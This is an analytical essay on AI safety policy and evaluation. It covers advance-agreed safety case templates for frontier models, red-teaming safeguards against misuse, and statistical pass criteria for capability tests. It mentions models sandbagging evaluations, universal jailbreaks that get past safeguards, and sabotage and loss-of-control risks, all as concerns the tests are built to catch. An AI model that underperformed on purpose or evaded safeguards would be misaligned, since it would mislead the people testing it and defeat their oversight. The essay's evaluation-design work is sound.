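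*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes federal legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that build better AI systems, and government control over the pace of frontier development, including a power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

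Parts of the outline build on Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for developers to publish summaries of their tests, regular risk reports and a safety framework, and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reported that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These rules would settle who reviews a company and how often, but they would not require the evaluator to accept a test or a passing score in advance.

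The new idea most relevant to review time is a speed limit, under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

Amodei would add time after training, whereas advance agreement moves work to before training ends. The invented ten-week review takes 70 days, so it would fit into a 90-day wait without any early planning. It would fit into 60 days only if the two sides had done some of the work beforehand, and 14 days would be far too short. The wait also applies to using a model to develop its successor, so a company could still be in a hurry to sell the model to customers. That hurry is what leaves most outside reviewers short of time today.

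The proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening their competitors.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company and a short waiting period, so such a law would be easier for it to obey than for a competitor with neither. But a compulsory wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most, and that may well be Anthropic. A lot would depend on who wrote the detailed tests and thresholds. If Congress left those to an agency that relied on Anthropic's own methods, Sacks's complaint would be much harder to dismiss.

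## Argument templates written before a model's abilities are known

A developer who wants to agree on a safety argument with reviewers during training has to write it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But much of the argument doesn't depend on the model's abilities, such as who might attack a power company, what skills that takes, which tests measure those skills, and how well people do on the tests without help. The developer can write these parts early and leave gaps for the model's scores.

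### Patterns, templates and staged safety cases

Safety engineers used to reuse arguments by copying text from the last project's safety case. In *Safety Case Patterns*, from the late 1990s, Kelly and McDermid pointed out that the copied argument might depend on an assumption that was false for the new system, and that if it contained a mistake, nobody could trace where the mistake had spread.

They proposed collecting good arguments as patterns, an idea that software designers had taken from the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks in it, and filling in the blanks for a particular system is called instantiation. One of their patterns supports the claim that an unnamed system is safe with a claim for each of the system's functions and a claim that the functions do not interact dangerously. Symbols on each pattern's diagram show which boxes still need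 a name or number and which claims still need support. Each pattern comes with notes on where to use it and where not to.

Kelly and McDermid wanted to reuse parts of safety cases, not whole ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "pattern" for such parts and uses "template" for the blueprint of a complete case. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute also write sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for one system.

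*Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, describes a British military standard that called for at least three versions of a safety case: a preliminary one after the review of the system's requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before use. At the preliminary stage, the developer has no detailed design to test but can set out the hazards, the safety targets and the kinds of evidence it expects to produce. Sending this to the regulator gives the two sides an early chance to agree on the approach, "even if only informally".

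In one example, involving a new kind of controller for aircraft engines, the control system was allowed one failure per million flight hours, and the designers could choose between one extremely reliable component and several that backed each other up. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* describes a similar approach in a helicopter project. The project's preliminary case had to contain the complete argument but only proposals for the evidence, because design changes would become far more expensive once manufacturing began.

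Reviewers must understand an argument before they can agree to it, and safety engineers often write badly. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, reports that companies agreed on their arguments faster when they drew them as diagrams. He gives no figures, and his own university had developed the diagram notation, but the muddled paragraph he reprints from a real safety case makes the claim believable.

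The aircraft engineers had a large advantage over AI developers because they knew the main hazards of an engine, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight, and could choose a design that avoided them. Lee and colleagues stress that a model's capabilities are "discovered after training". So besides the blanks for numbers that an engine template needs, a model template must allow for results that call for a different argument altogether.

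### A template for arguing that a model cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary skills. The template is meant for release decisions, but most of it does not depend on having a finished model.

The templates use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence supports the most specific claims, and arguments are the rules that connect one level to the next. One kind of argument, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Another, substitution, replaces a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. For example, a tester cannot directly check that a model is bad at finding weaknesses in real software, but can check that it failed a set of practice tasks. The substitution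 works only if the practice tasks resemble the real work, so the developer has to state and support that as a separate claim. The notation also includes defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words, without a probability.

The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with no technical expertise looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The AI model would be dangerous if it let this person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model too weak to help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This shortcut works only if the same attacks are easy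 for people and for AI models, which may not be the case.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, which testers already use and in which the model must find hidden text. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only internet search, and the developer uses their scores to decide what model score would be worrying. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose tasks they expect the model to fail, so Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders validate the choice.

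The third step is to choose the evaluation settings, such as a human uplift study or an automated test in which the model works alone. A developer may need both, since an attacker with some technical skill could build an automated agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer runs the tests and fills in the results to support the claim that the model stayed below the limit in each setting. The developer also has to show that the testers elicited the model's abilities thoroughly. Training the model further on similar tasks should help expose sandbagging, but it can fail. A hostile state might also use a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model better than any evaluator could. Setting the limit low leaves some room for this. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.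 Given what experiments have shown, a reviewer should now ask for more evidence of this than they did.

A developer could complete the first two steps, and much of the third, before training ends. The studies of human performance are slow and expensive, but they don't need the new model. The model's test results have to wait. Part of the judgement about whether testers tried hard enough also has to wait, because better ways to draw out a model's abilities may appear during training.

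### Arguing from safeguards when the model is capable

The inability argument fails if the model scores too high. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that tests have already shown that the unprotected model would meaningfully help an attacker, so the developer argues instead that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold.

The argument has three main claims. The first is that the model could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along a particular route to harm. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold. The third is that the developer will keep those safeguards in place for as long as people can use the model.

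In the example, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate AI systems to block those the model doesn't refuse, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report ways around these safeguards. A red team then tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Its members are at least as capable as the novices they stand in for, and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer records how many hours each member spends getting each answer. The developer doesn't ban anyone during this test, so a second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's hours.

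The developer then has to decide whether those hours are enough to put off a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues do this with a simple formula for the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for one with the protected model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

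The formula represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice needs 200 answers and the model without safeguards gives ten a day. The novice has them all in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 100 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and most novices will have given up by then.

Attackers keep looking for holes after release, so the red team must keep looking too. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough time, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They don't claim that a real model would behave this way. They say a month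 would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause within days, and they leave that problem open.

A reviewer could accept the threshold, the set of harmful requests, the red team's qualifications and the formula before training ends. Experts could also estimate in advance how many people would attempt the attack and how long they would persist. But they must test the unprotected model before they can judge how much it improves a novice's chances, and the final answer depends heavily on that judgement. The developer and the reviewer could name the experts beforehand to stop the developer from seeking out an optimistic one.

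Neither argument deals with a capable model that might cause harm of its own accord. A template can include a place for such an argument long before anyone knows how to make it. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for more capable models. One relied on examining a model's internal workings and another on analysing the incentives its training had given it. Anthropic acknowledged that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The AI Security Institute planned its own sketches for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control.

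### One template, two sets of results

A developer that doesn't know how capable its model will be can prepare two arguments and use the test results to choose between them. Kelly and McDermid published a pattern that branches in this way, according to whether a hazard is intolerable, tolerable or negligible. The engineer must eliminate or reduce an intolerable hazard. For a tolerable hazard, the engineer must show that the cost of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit. For a negligible hazard, the engineer only has to show that it is negligible. If a repair makes an intolerable hazard tolerable, the engineer must also complete the argument for tolerable hazards. Lee and colleagues' collection of patterns for AI includes one for decisions that depend on thresholds.

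In this invented example, a developer is training a model and hopes to publish its weights so that anyone can download and run it. The template concerns novices who might use the model to attack water companies. In tests of people, novices solved 10% of the agreed tasks and apprentices solved 40%. The developer and reviewers set the limit for an inability argument at 25%, well below the apprentices' score. They also have to settle how sure they must be, statistically, that the model's true score is under 25%.

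If the model scores between 25% and 70%, the developer must argue from safeguards. Above 70%, neither argument applies, and the reviewer begins a full review with no agreement in force.

| Box | Agreed during training | Model scores 15% | Model scores 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target | Novices, water companies | No change | No change |
| Proxy tasks | 60 capture-the-flag exercises | No change | No change |
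| Limit for inability | Below 25% | Met | Not met |
| Main argument | Left open | Inability | Safeguards |
| Form of release | Download or hosted service | Either | Hosted service only |
| Red team's time to get past safeguards | At least 100 hours | Not needed | 160 hours |
| Time to close a hole | At most 7 days | Not needed | 21 days |
| Outcome for this risk | Left open | Pass | Fail |

If the model scores 15%, the reviewer checks that the developer ran the agreed tests properly and tried hard enough to get a good performance from the model. The safeguard boxes stay empty, and the developer may publish the weights as far as this risk is concerned.

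A score of 45% leaves the attacker, the target and the tasks unchanged, but it changes the conclusion drawn from the tasks. It also changes the form of release, even though that comes near the top of the argument. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can neither monitor what they do with them nor take the model back, so an argument from safeguards works only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer that had promised its customers a downloadable model would have to break that promise to use this argument.

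The safeguards do well against the red team, but in a practice drill the developer takes 21 days to fix a vulnerability. The agreed limit is seven days, because experts think a novice could carry out the attack in two weeks. The developer changes its response procedure to cut off access while engineers work on the fix, and in a second drill the response takes four days. The reviewer then needs to examine only the new procedure and the second drill.

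Early agreement saves time in the second outcome only if the developer has prepared for it. Recruiting a red team and assembling a set of harmful requests could easily take longer than running the capability tests. If the developer starts only after seeing the 45% result, the reviewer will have to wait. Preparing for both outcomes means doing some work that nobody will use, so for a model expected to score around 15%, a developer might reasonably risk not preparing for the second.

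### Hardened templates and divided safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the field's vocabulary without enough of its practice. They criticize a suggestion in *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), to turn safety arguments into hard standards. A safety case is supposed to suit a particular system in a particular setting and change as they do. If a template becomes a rule, a developer can complete every section without asking whether those sections are the right ones for its system. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

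Kelly and McDermid, who originated argument patterns, said that they had no interest in "hard and fast rules". An advance agreement can avoid some of the problems of a rigid template by covering only one model and listing the conditions under which the template applies. But a template that either side can rewrite at will saves no time. The agreement should therefore set in advance the parts a developer would most want to change after a bad result, such as the tasks and the limits. It should still be easy to add a claim about a danger that nobody had considered.

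Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage. They argue that decisions at one stage affect the next, and that separate documents hide the connections. In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that AI is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper divides the work into components, including a "pretraining safety case". This component is the closest to early agreement, since a developer would write it before training starts.

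Suppose a developer removes material about dangerous pathogens from the training data and says so in its pre-training safety case. Release reviewers need to know whether the filter worked, but if the pre-training case has been closed, they may never ask. Kelly's staged safety cases could help, because the preliminary, interim and operational versions are all versions of a single argument. A commitment made in the preliminary version stays open until someone supplies the evidence for it.

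Writing the template early also partly answers the broader complaint. Feakins and colleagues want developers to change how they train a model in response to safety concerns, for instance to limit its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. A developer has a practical reason to make such changes if it sees before training how much harder the safeguards argument will be than the inability argument. A developer that learns this after training will mostly look for better filters.

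### Whether arguing for safety distorts judgement

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objects to asking researchers to write safety cases because it puts them in the position of defending the model, which he argues damages their thinking. He says the problem is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a good case, and would press them to make it look as good as possible.

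He would rather have companies publish risk reports that present the significant evidence about current risks, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, along with the strongest arguments on both sides. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and anything the company had removed from it.

Greenblatt agrees with the obvious reply that the burden of proof belongs on the developer. If a company only has to report evidence of danger, finding none looks like permission to go ahead, even when the company has hardly looked. But he expects that in practice companies will write bad safety cases and that pointing out how bad they are won't be enough to make anyone act.

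Writing the argument before the results exist removes one source of bias, because the writers do not yet know which inconvenient scores they will have to explain away. Their employer's interests can still bias them, and they can still choose easy tasks and generous limits. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* names confirmation bias as a fault of current practice and proposes changing how people write safety cases so that they look for ways the system may be unsafe. A reviewer could require this by refusing to accept a template until it answered its defeaters, the possible reasons its argument could fail.

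One expert's testimony also suggests that the exercise can improve someone's thinking. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert opinions, this person worries about failures that several copies of a model might share. They say that few people are working on the problem, and that they wouldn't be either if they hadn't tried to imagine a comprehensive safety case. This is a single anecdote, and no experiment supports Greenblatt's claim about researchers' psychology either.

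Greenblatt's objection seems strongest where reviewers have no power to refuse. He was writing about what companies should disclose, and a commenter on his post pointed out that things would be quite different if somebody evaluated the safety case and could hold up the company's work. Most reviewers of frontier models cannot do that today. Greenblatt suggests a workable compromise in which the developer includes a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. An agreed template could go into the same report, alongside any evidence it does not cover.

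### Abilities that no branch covers

A branching template can cover different levels of an ability only if its writers anticipated that ability. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier safety cases.

Their own template is meant to cover the gap by dividing all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The developer tests the model on conventional attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer offers evidence that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

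Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template goes straight from a claim to evidence with no argument in between. The claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks, but the evidence shows only that the developer has plans for reacting to one. To connect the two, the developer would have to argue that it will notice an attack and act before the damage becomes unacceptable, which a reviewer who accepted the template as drawn would have to assume. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it: the harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market.

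A more cautious template would require a full review of any important unforeseen ability, as the invented template does for scores above 70%. That prevents the developer from claiming that an old agreement covers a new danger, but it does not help anyone notice the danger. Lee and colleagues treat discovery as a continuing part of the safety case, whose scope changes as testing reveals new abilities and failures. Under an advance agreement, the reviewer would need some testing time with no agreed tasks, and the developer would have to accept beforehand that a serious finding from that time could stop a release even if the model had passed everything else.

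## Fixing the evidence and the pass criteria before the results

An argument template leaves places for evidence, and someone has to decide what evidence is good enough to fill them. A developer that decides after seeing the results can choose the test, scoring rule or comparison that suits it, perhaps without realising. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, and their main remedy is prespecification, which means making these choices before seeing the results.

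### How choosing afterwards produces false results

Suppose a researcher tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the drug does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. A single test therefore gives a false positive with probability *a* = 0.05.

Now suppose the researcher measures *k* different outcomes. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests are independent, all *k* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

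1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

With 12 outcomes this comes to 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, and with 20 it is 64%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to move together. For example, a patient whose blood pressure falls is also less likely to have a stroke. This usually makes the true figure lower, but it is still well above 5%.

When a researcher reports the one success and leaves out the eleven failures, readers find the problem hard to spot because none of the reported numbers are made up. Naming one main outcome beforehand brings the chance of a false positive on that outcome back to 5%. The researcher can still report the other eleven, but readers know to treat a success among them as a lead to follow up.

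### Analysis plans, registers and registered reports

A statistical analysis plan sets out how researchers will get from their data to a conclusion. It specifies the main outcome and when they will measure it, the statistical model, which patients they will exclude and how they will handle missing data. According to *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019), researchers following the international guideline ICH E9 should specify the model fully and explain beforehand how preliminary results might change it. The plan prevents outcome switching, in which researchers report a different outcome from the one they planned without saying so, but only if someone else can see the plan and its date.

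Trial registration makes public the outcomes researchers plan to measure and the date they registered them. The law in the United States and many other places requires researchers to enter these outcomes in a database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps the earlier versions. Registration makes switched outcomes easier to catch because anyone can compare the published paper with the entry, but it doesn't ensure that someone will.

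With a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods, and decides whether to publish the study, before the results exist. The researchers have much less reason to change which outcomes they report, because the journal will publish disappointing results too. This is the closest of these arrangements to an advance agreement, since an outsider has judged the plan and committed to publishing the results. However, a journal risks little by committing, because the worst it can expect is an uninteresting article, whereas a reviewer who commits to passing an AI model could end up approving a dangerous one.

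### The evidence that prespecification works

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

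That drop is striking, but other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some rival explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo as the comparison (64% against 60%), and drug companies still helped to pay for nearly all of them. It is harder to rule out that the good heart drugs had already been found and the later trials were testing weaker ideas. Their list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those researchers must have registered partway through, which is better than registering afterwards but is not the registration before the start that people usually imagine.

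Another of their figures is more persuasive because it comes from the later trials alone. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment. A low success rate is normal for big trials, though two in 25 is low even by that standard.

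The gap in psychology is just as wide. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers chose their own format, so those who picked registered reports may have been testing ideas they already doubted. Preregistration without a journal's prior review may achieve much less. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. If the difference between registered reports and preregistration alone is real, having an outsider accept the plan matters more than recording when it was written.

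Researchers also ignore their own registrations. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against their earlier protocols or registry entries. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper admitted the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed correcting. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes named in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, which averaged 12 per trial. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

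Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting rules that the papers failed to meet. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which is little compared with the work of running one, but apparently none of the editors had assigned anyone to do it. Under an advance agreement, the reviewer would be responsible for checking and could withhold a pass.

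### Why a safety test needs the opposite precautions

A developer making an inability argument wants its tests to find nothing, unlike a drug company, which wants its trial to find an effect. Finding nothing is easy under the usual statistical rules, because a small study, a badly written prompt or a tool that keeps crashing can each produce that result.

Statisticians measure this weakness as power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. In an invented uplift study, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task using only internet search, and the reviewer would worry if the model raised that to 30%. With 20 people in each group and the usual 5% limit on false positives, the study has a power of about 47%. Even if the model really tripled the success rate, the result would be "no significant difference" more than half the time. To detect that increase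 95% of the time, the developer would need about 84 people in each group.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that 95% figure for uplift studies because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It also recommends that researchers base the size of the study on the smallest effect that matters for safety, and that the national AI safety institutes register and review the plans, with access controls for sensitive ones.

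Selective reporting can also hide a dangerous model. A test with 80% power misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the developer tries five independent set-ups with that power and reports only the lowest score, the earlier formula gives a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance that the reported result misses the danger.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result has to reach the 0.5% level to count. This protects patients from useless drugs, but in a safety study it can hide real dangers, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to report the uncorrected results as well. Without the correction, a harmless model will trigger at least one false alarm in ten independent tests about 40% of the time. A developer could fairly object to losing a launch over one false alarm, so the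 developer and reviewers should agree beforehand on how to respond to a single alarm, such as by repeating that test with new participants.

Equivalence testing deals with the problem more directly. The researcher first picks a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that big until the data show otherwise. The full test covers differences in both directions, but for safety only an increase in danger matters.

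Suppose the margin in the laboratory study is 20 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, two succeed without the model and five with it. An ordinary test would find no significant difference. But the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 34 points, so the model fails the equivalence test. Now suppose each group has 84 people, and eight succeed without the model and 13 with it. The upper limit falls to about 14 points, which is within the margin, so the model passes.

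### What a clean result can show

Many safety tests end with no harmful results at all, and a simple calculation shows how much comfort to take from that. If the model produces something harmful in a fraction *p* of trials, *n* independent trials will all be clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*. So

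*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 60 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful answers puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%. If people sent the model a million similar requests, it could still answer thousands of them harmfully. A model that does harm once in every 1,000 trials would get through all 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time. Cutting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. It takes about 30,000 for a model that does harm once in 10,000 trials, and 299 for one that does harm once in 100. Kaur therefore considers such tests useful for finding common failures but far too small for rare ones.

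The number of prompts can also mislead. If they come in families of ten that differ mainly in wording, the answers within a family will be similar. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 within families, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur gives an example of confusion over what to count. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a worrying response to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't include enough detail to work out what share of the 1,640 responses were worrying. An evaluation plan should therefore specify whether the unit is a prompt, a response or a whole attack.

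In expert red-teaming, a whole attack counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages that each build on the last. One trial can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

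Kaur also shows how to choose the strength of evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the test results then have to lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. To distinguish a model that does harm once in 100 trials from one that does harm half as often, the regulator needs 915 trials without harm. If the rate is once in 10,000 trials instead, the regulator needs about 92,000. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble what real attackers would send, which running more prompts cannot establish.

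The rule of three and equivalence testing both start from the assumption that the model is dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to run a bigger study. Neither protects against weak elicitation. A tester who gives a capable model a broken tool 10,000 times will record 10,000 failures and calculate a very low upper bound on its success rate. The best defence is a positive control, in which the testers try their method on a model known to have the ability. If they can't find the ability there, their failure to find it in the new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

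### When a plan is worth having

Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, treat the plan as a way to handle a conflict of interest between two parties. A drug company wants approval and a regulator wants a correct decision. The company sees all its results and chooses which to report. It can't falsify a result but can hide one, because the regulator doesn't know which studies produced results. A plan lets the regulator use decision rules that the company could otherwise exploit. A rational person analysing data for their own use would not need a plan, since they have no reason to hide results from themselves.

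Their example has a company testing a drug at two sites. The first site has a 90% chance of producing data and the second a 50% chance. The regulator has three obvious options without a plan, and all of them are poor:

- It can analyse whatever the company sends. The company will then send the better result when it has both, and a useless drug will pass at least 9.75% of the time instead of 5%.
- It can insist on both results. But the company will have both only 45% of the time, so good drugs will often fail for lack of data.
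- It can use the first site alone and waste the second.

The company probably knows better than the regulator whether the second site will produce results. Kasy and Spiess show that the regulator does best by letting the company, before it sees any data, choose any test that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any result the company doesn't report. The company will choose a test that combines both sites if it is confident about the second, and one that uses only the first site if it has doubts.

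An AI developer likewise knows better than the reviewer which tests it can finish before release, so it makes sense for the developer to propose the plan and for the reviewer to check that it is strict enough. A missing result should then count against the model, and saying that the test crashed should not be enough to excuse it.

The comparison fails in two ways. The company in the model can hide a result but can't run a bad study on purpose, whereas a developer can get a low score by not trying hard. And if the reviewer receives the raw results of every run, the developer has nothing to hide, so a plan adds less protection, although it still saves time and stops either side from changing the threshold. A plan also can't cover every situation in advance. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) suggests reporting the planned result and an improved one side by side. This would work reasonably well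 for an AI review, provided that only the planned result could earn a pass.

### What AI companies say beforehand

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that developers were publishing test results without saying which results would have shown danger. OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons. The o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biological tests, but the company did not explain what result would have shown that the model could give this help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level exercises. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at these, but did not say what would count as sufficient. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six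 multiple-choice tests of knowledge about dangerous weapons without human scores for comparison.

Stein-Perlman also collected cases of weak elicitation. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 once it allowed the model several attempts. He admits to picking out the bad cases, because companies disclose too little for a fair survey. These models are now old, but poor disclosure continues. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published AI test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

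The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard would answer the main complaint by having developers say what would have changed their minds. Its model answer is an invented company that gives the British and American government institutes a rule before testing. The company will move its model up a risk level if at least three of five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
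- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protections.

This is far more specific than the reports Stein-Perlman criticised, and a reader can check whether the company kept to it. It also shows why a reviewer should examine the rule, not just receive it. A model could raise novices' success by 80 points, and every red-team attack on it could succeed, yet it would stay at the lower risk level because it met only two of the five conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* grades how well a company reports its tests, not whether the tests were good, so a bad rule could still earn full marks.

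A company can write such a rule for a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers showed how by registering an experiment on future language models in March 2026, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* reports the results. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to say which of 100 scientific reviews were written by AI; all the reviews dated from 2020, so the right answer was none. In the other, it had to say which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories; the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers looked for set-ups that made a model report a false effect, then ran the same set-ups on the next model to come out.

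Across all 20 models, some released before the registration and some after, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. Those totals include the registered experiment, in which the effect disappeared in six of seven cases on xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after the registration.

Much of that success may have come from lucky set-ups failing on the next model. On the diary task, the researchers counted any score of 53% or more as a false effect. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so a lucky set-up should fail on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 73% they found. Registration is useful against luck as well as trickery, but this result is weak evidence of how well it would work when a developer tunes its test on one of its own checkpoints. The finished model will resemble that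 checkpoint far more than Grok resembles a model from OpenAI, so a flattering set-up would probably carry over more often.

The registration's rule for which future models would count is worth copying. It excluded small and specialised versions, and any model whose answers were unusable more than half the time. An evaluation plan needs an equally exact definition of "the finished model". Otherwise, the developer can test several versions and then choose among them.

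### A complete pass criterion

The invented template for attacks on water companies set the limit for an inability argument at 25% of 60 capture-the-flag exercises, but left open how sure the reviewer had to be. A full pass criterion for it might read:

1. The developer claims that the model would solve fewer than 25% of exercises of this kind. Both sides assume that the claim is false unless the results reject that assumption with 95% confidence.
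2. The developer tests the version it intends to release, without the training that makes it refuse requests. If it trains the model any further, it repeats the test.
3. The model gets five attempts at each of the 60 exercises, with internet access and standard hacking tools, and up to four hours per attempt. It has solved an exercise if any attempt finds the hidden text.
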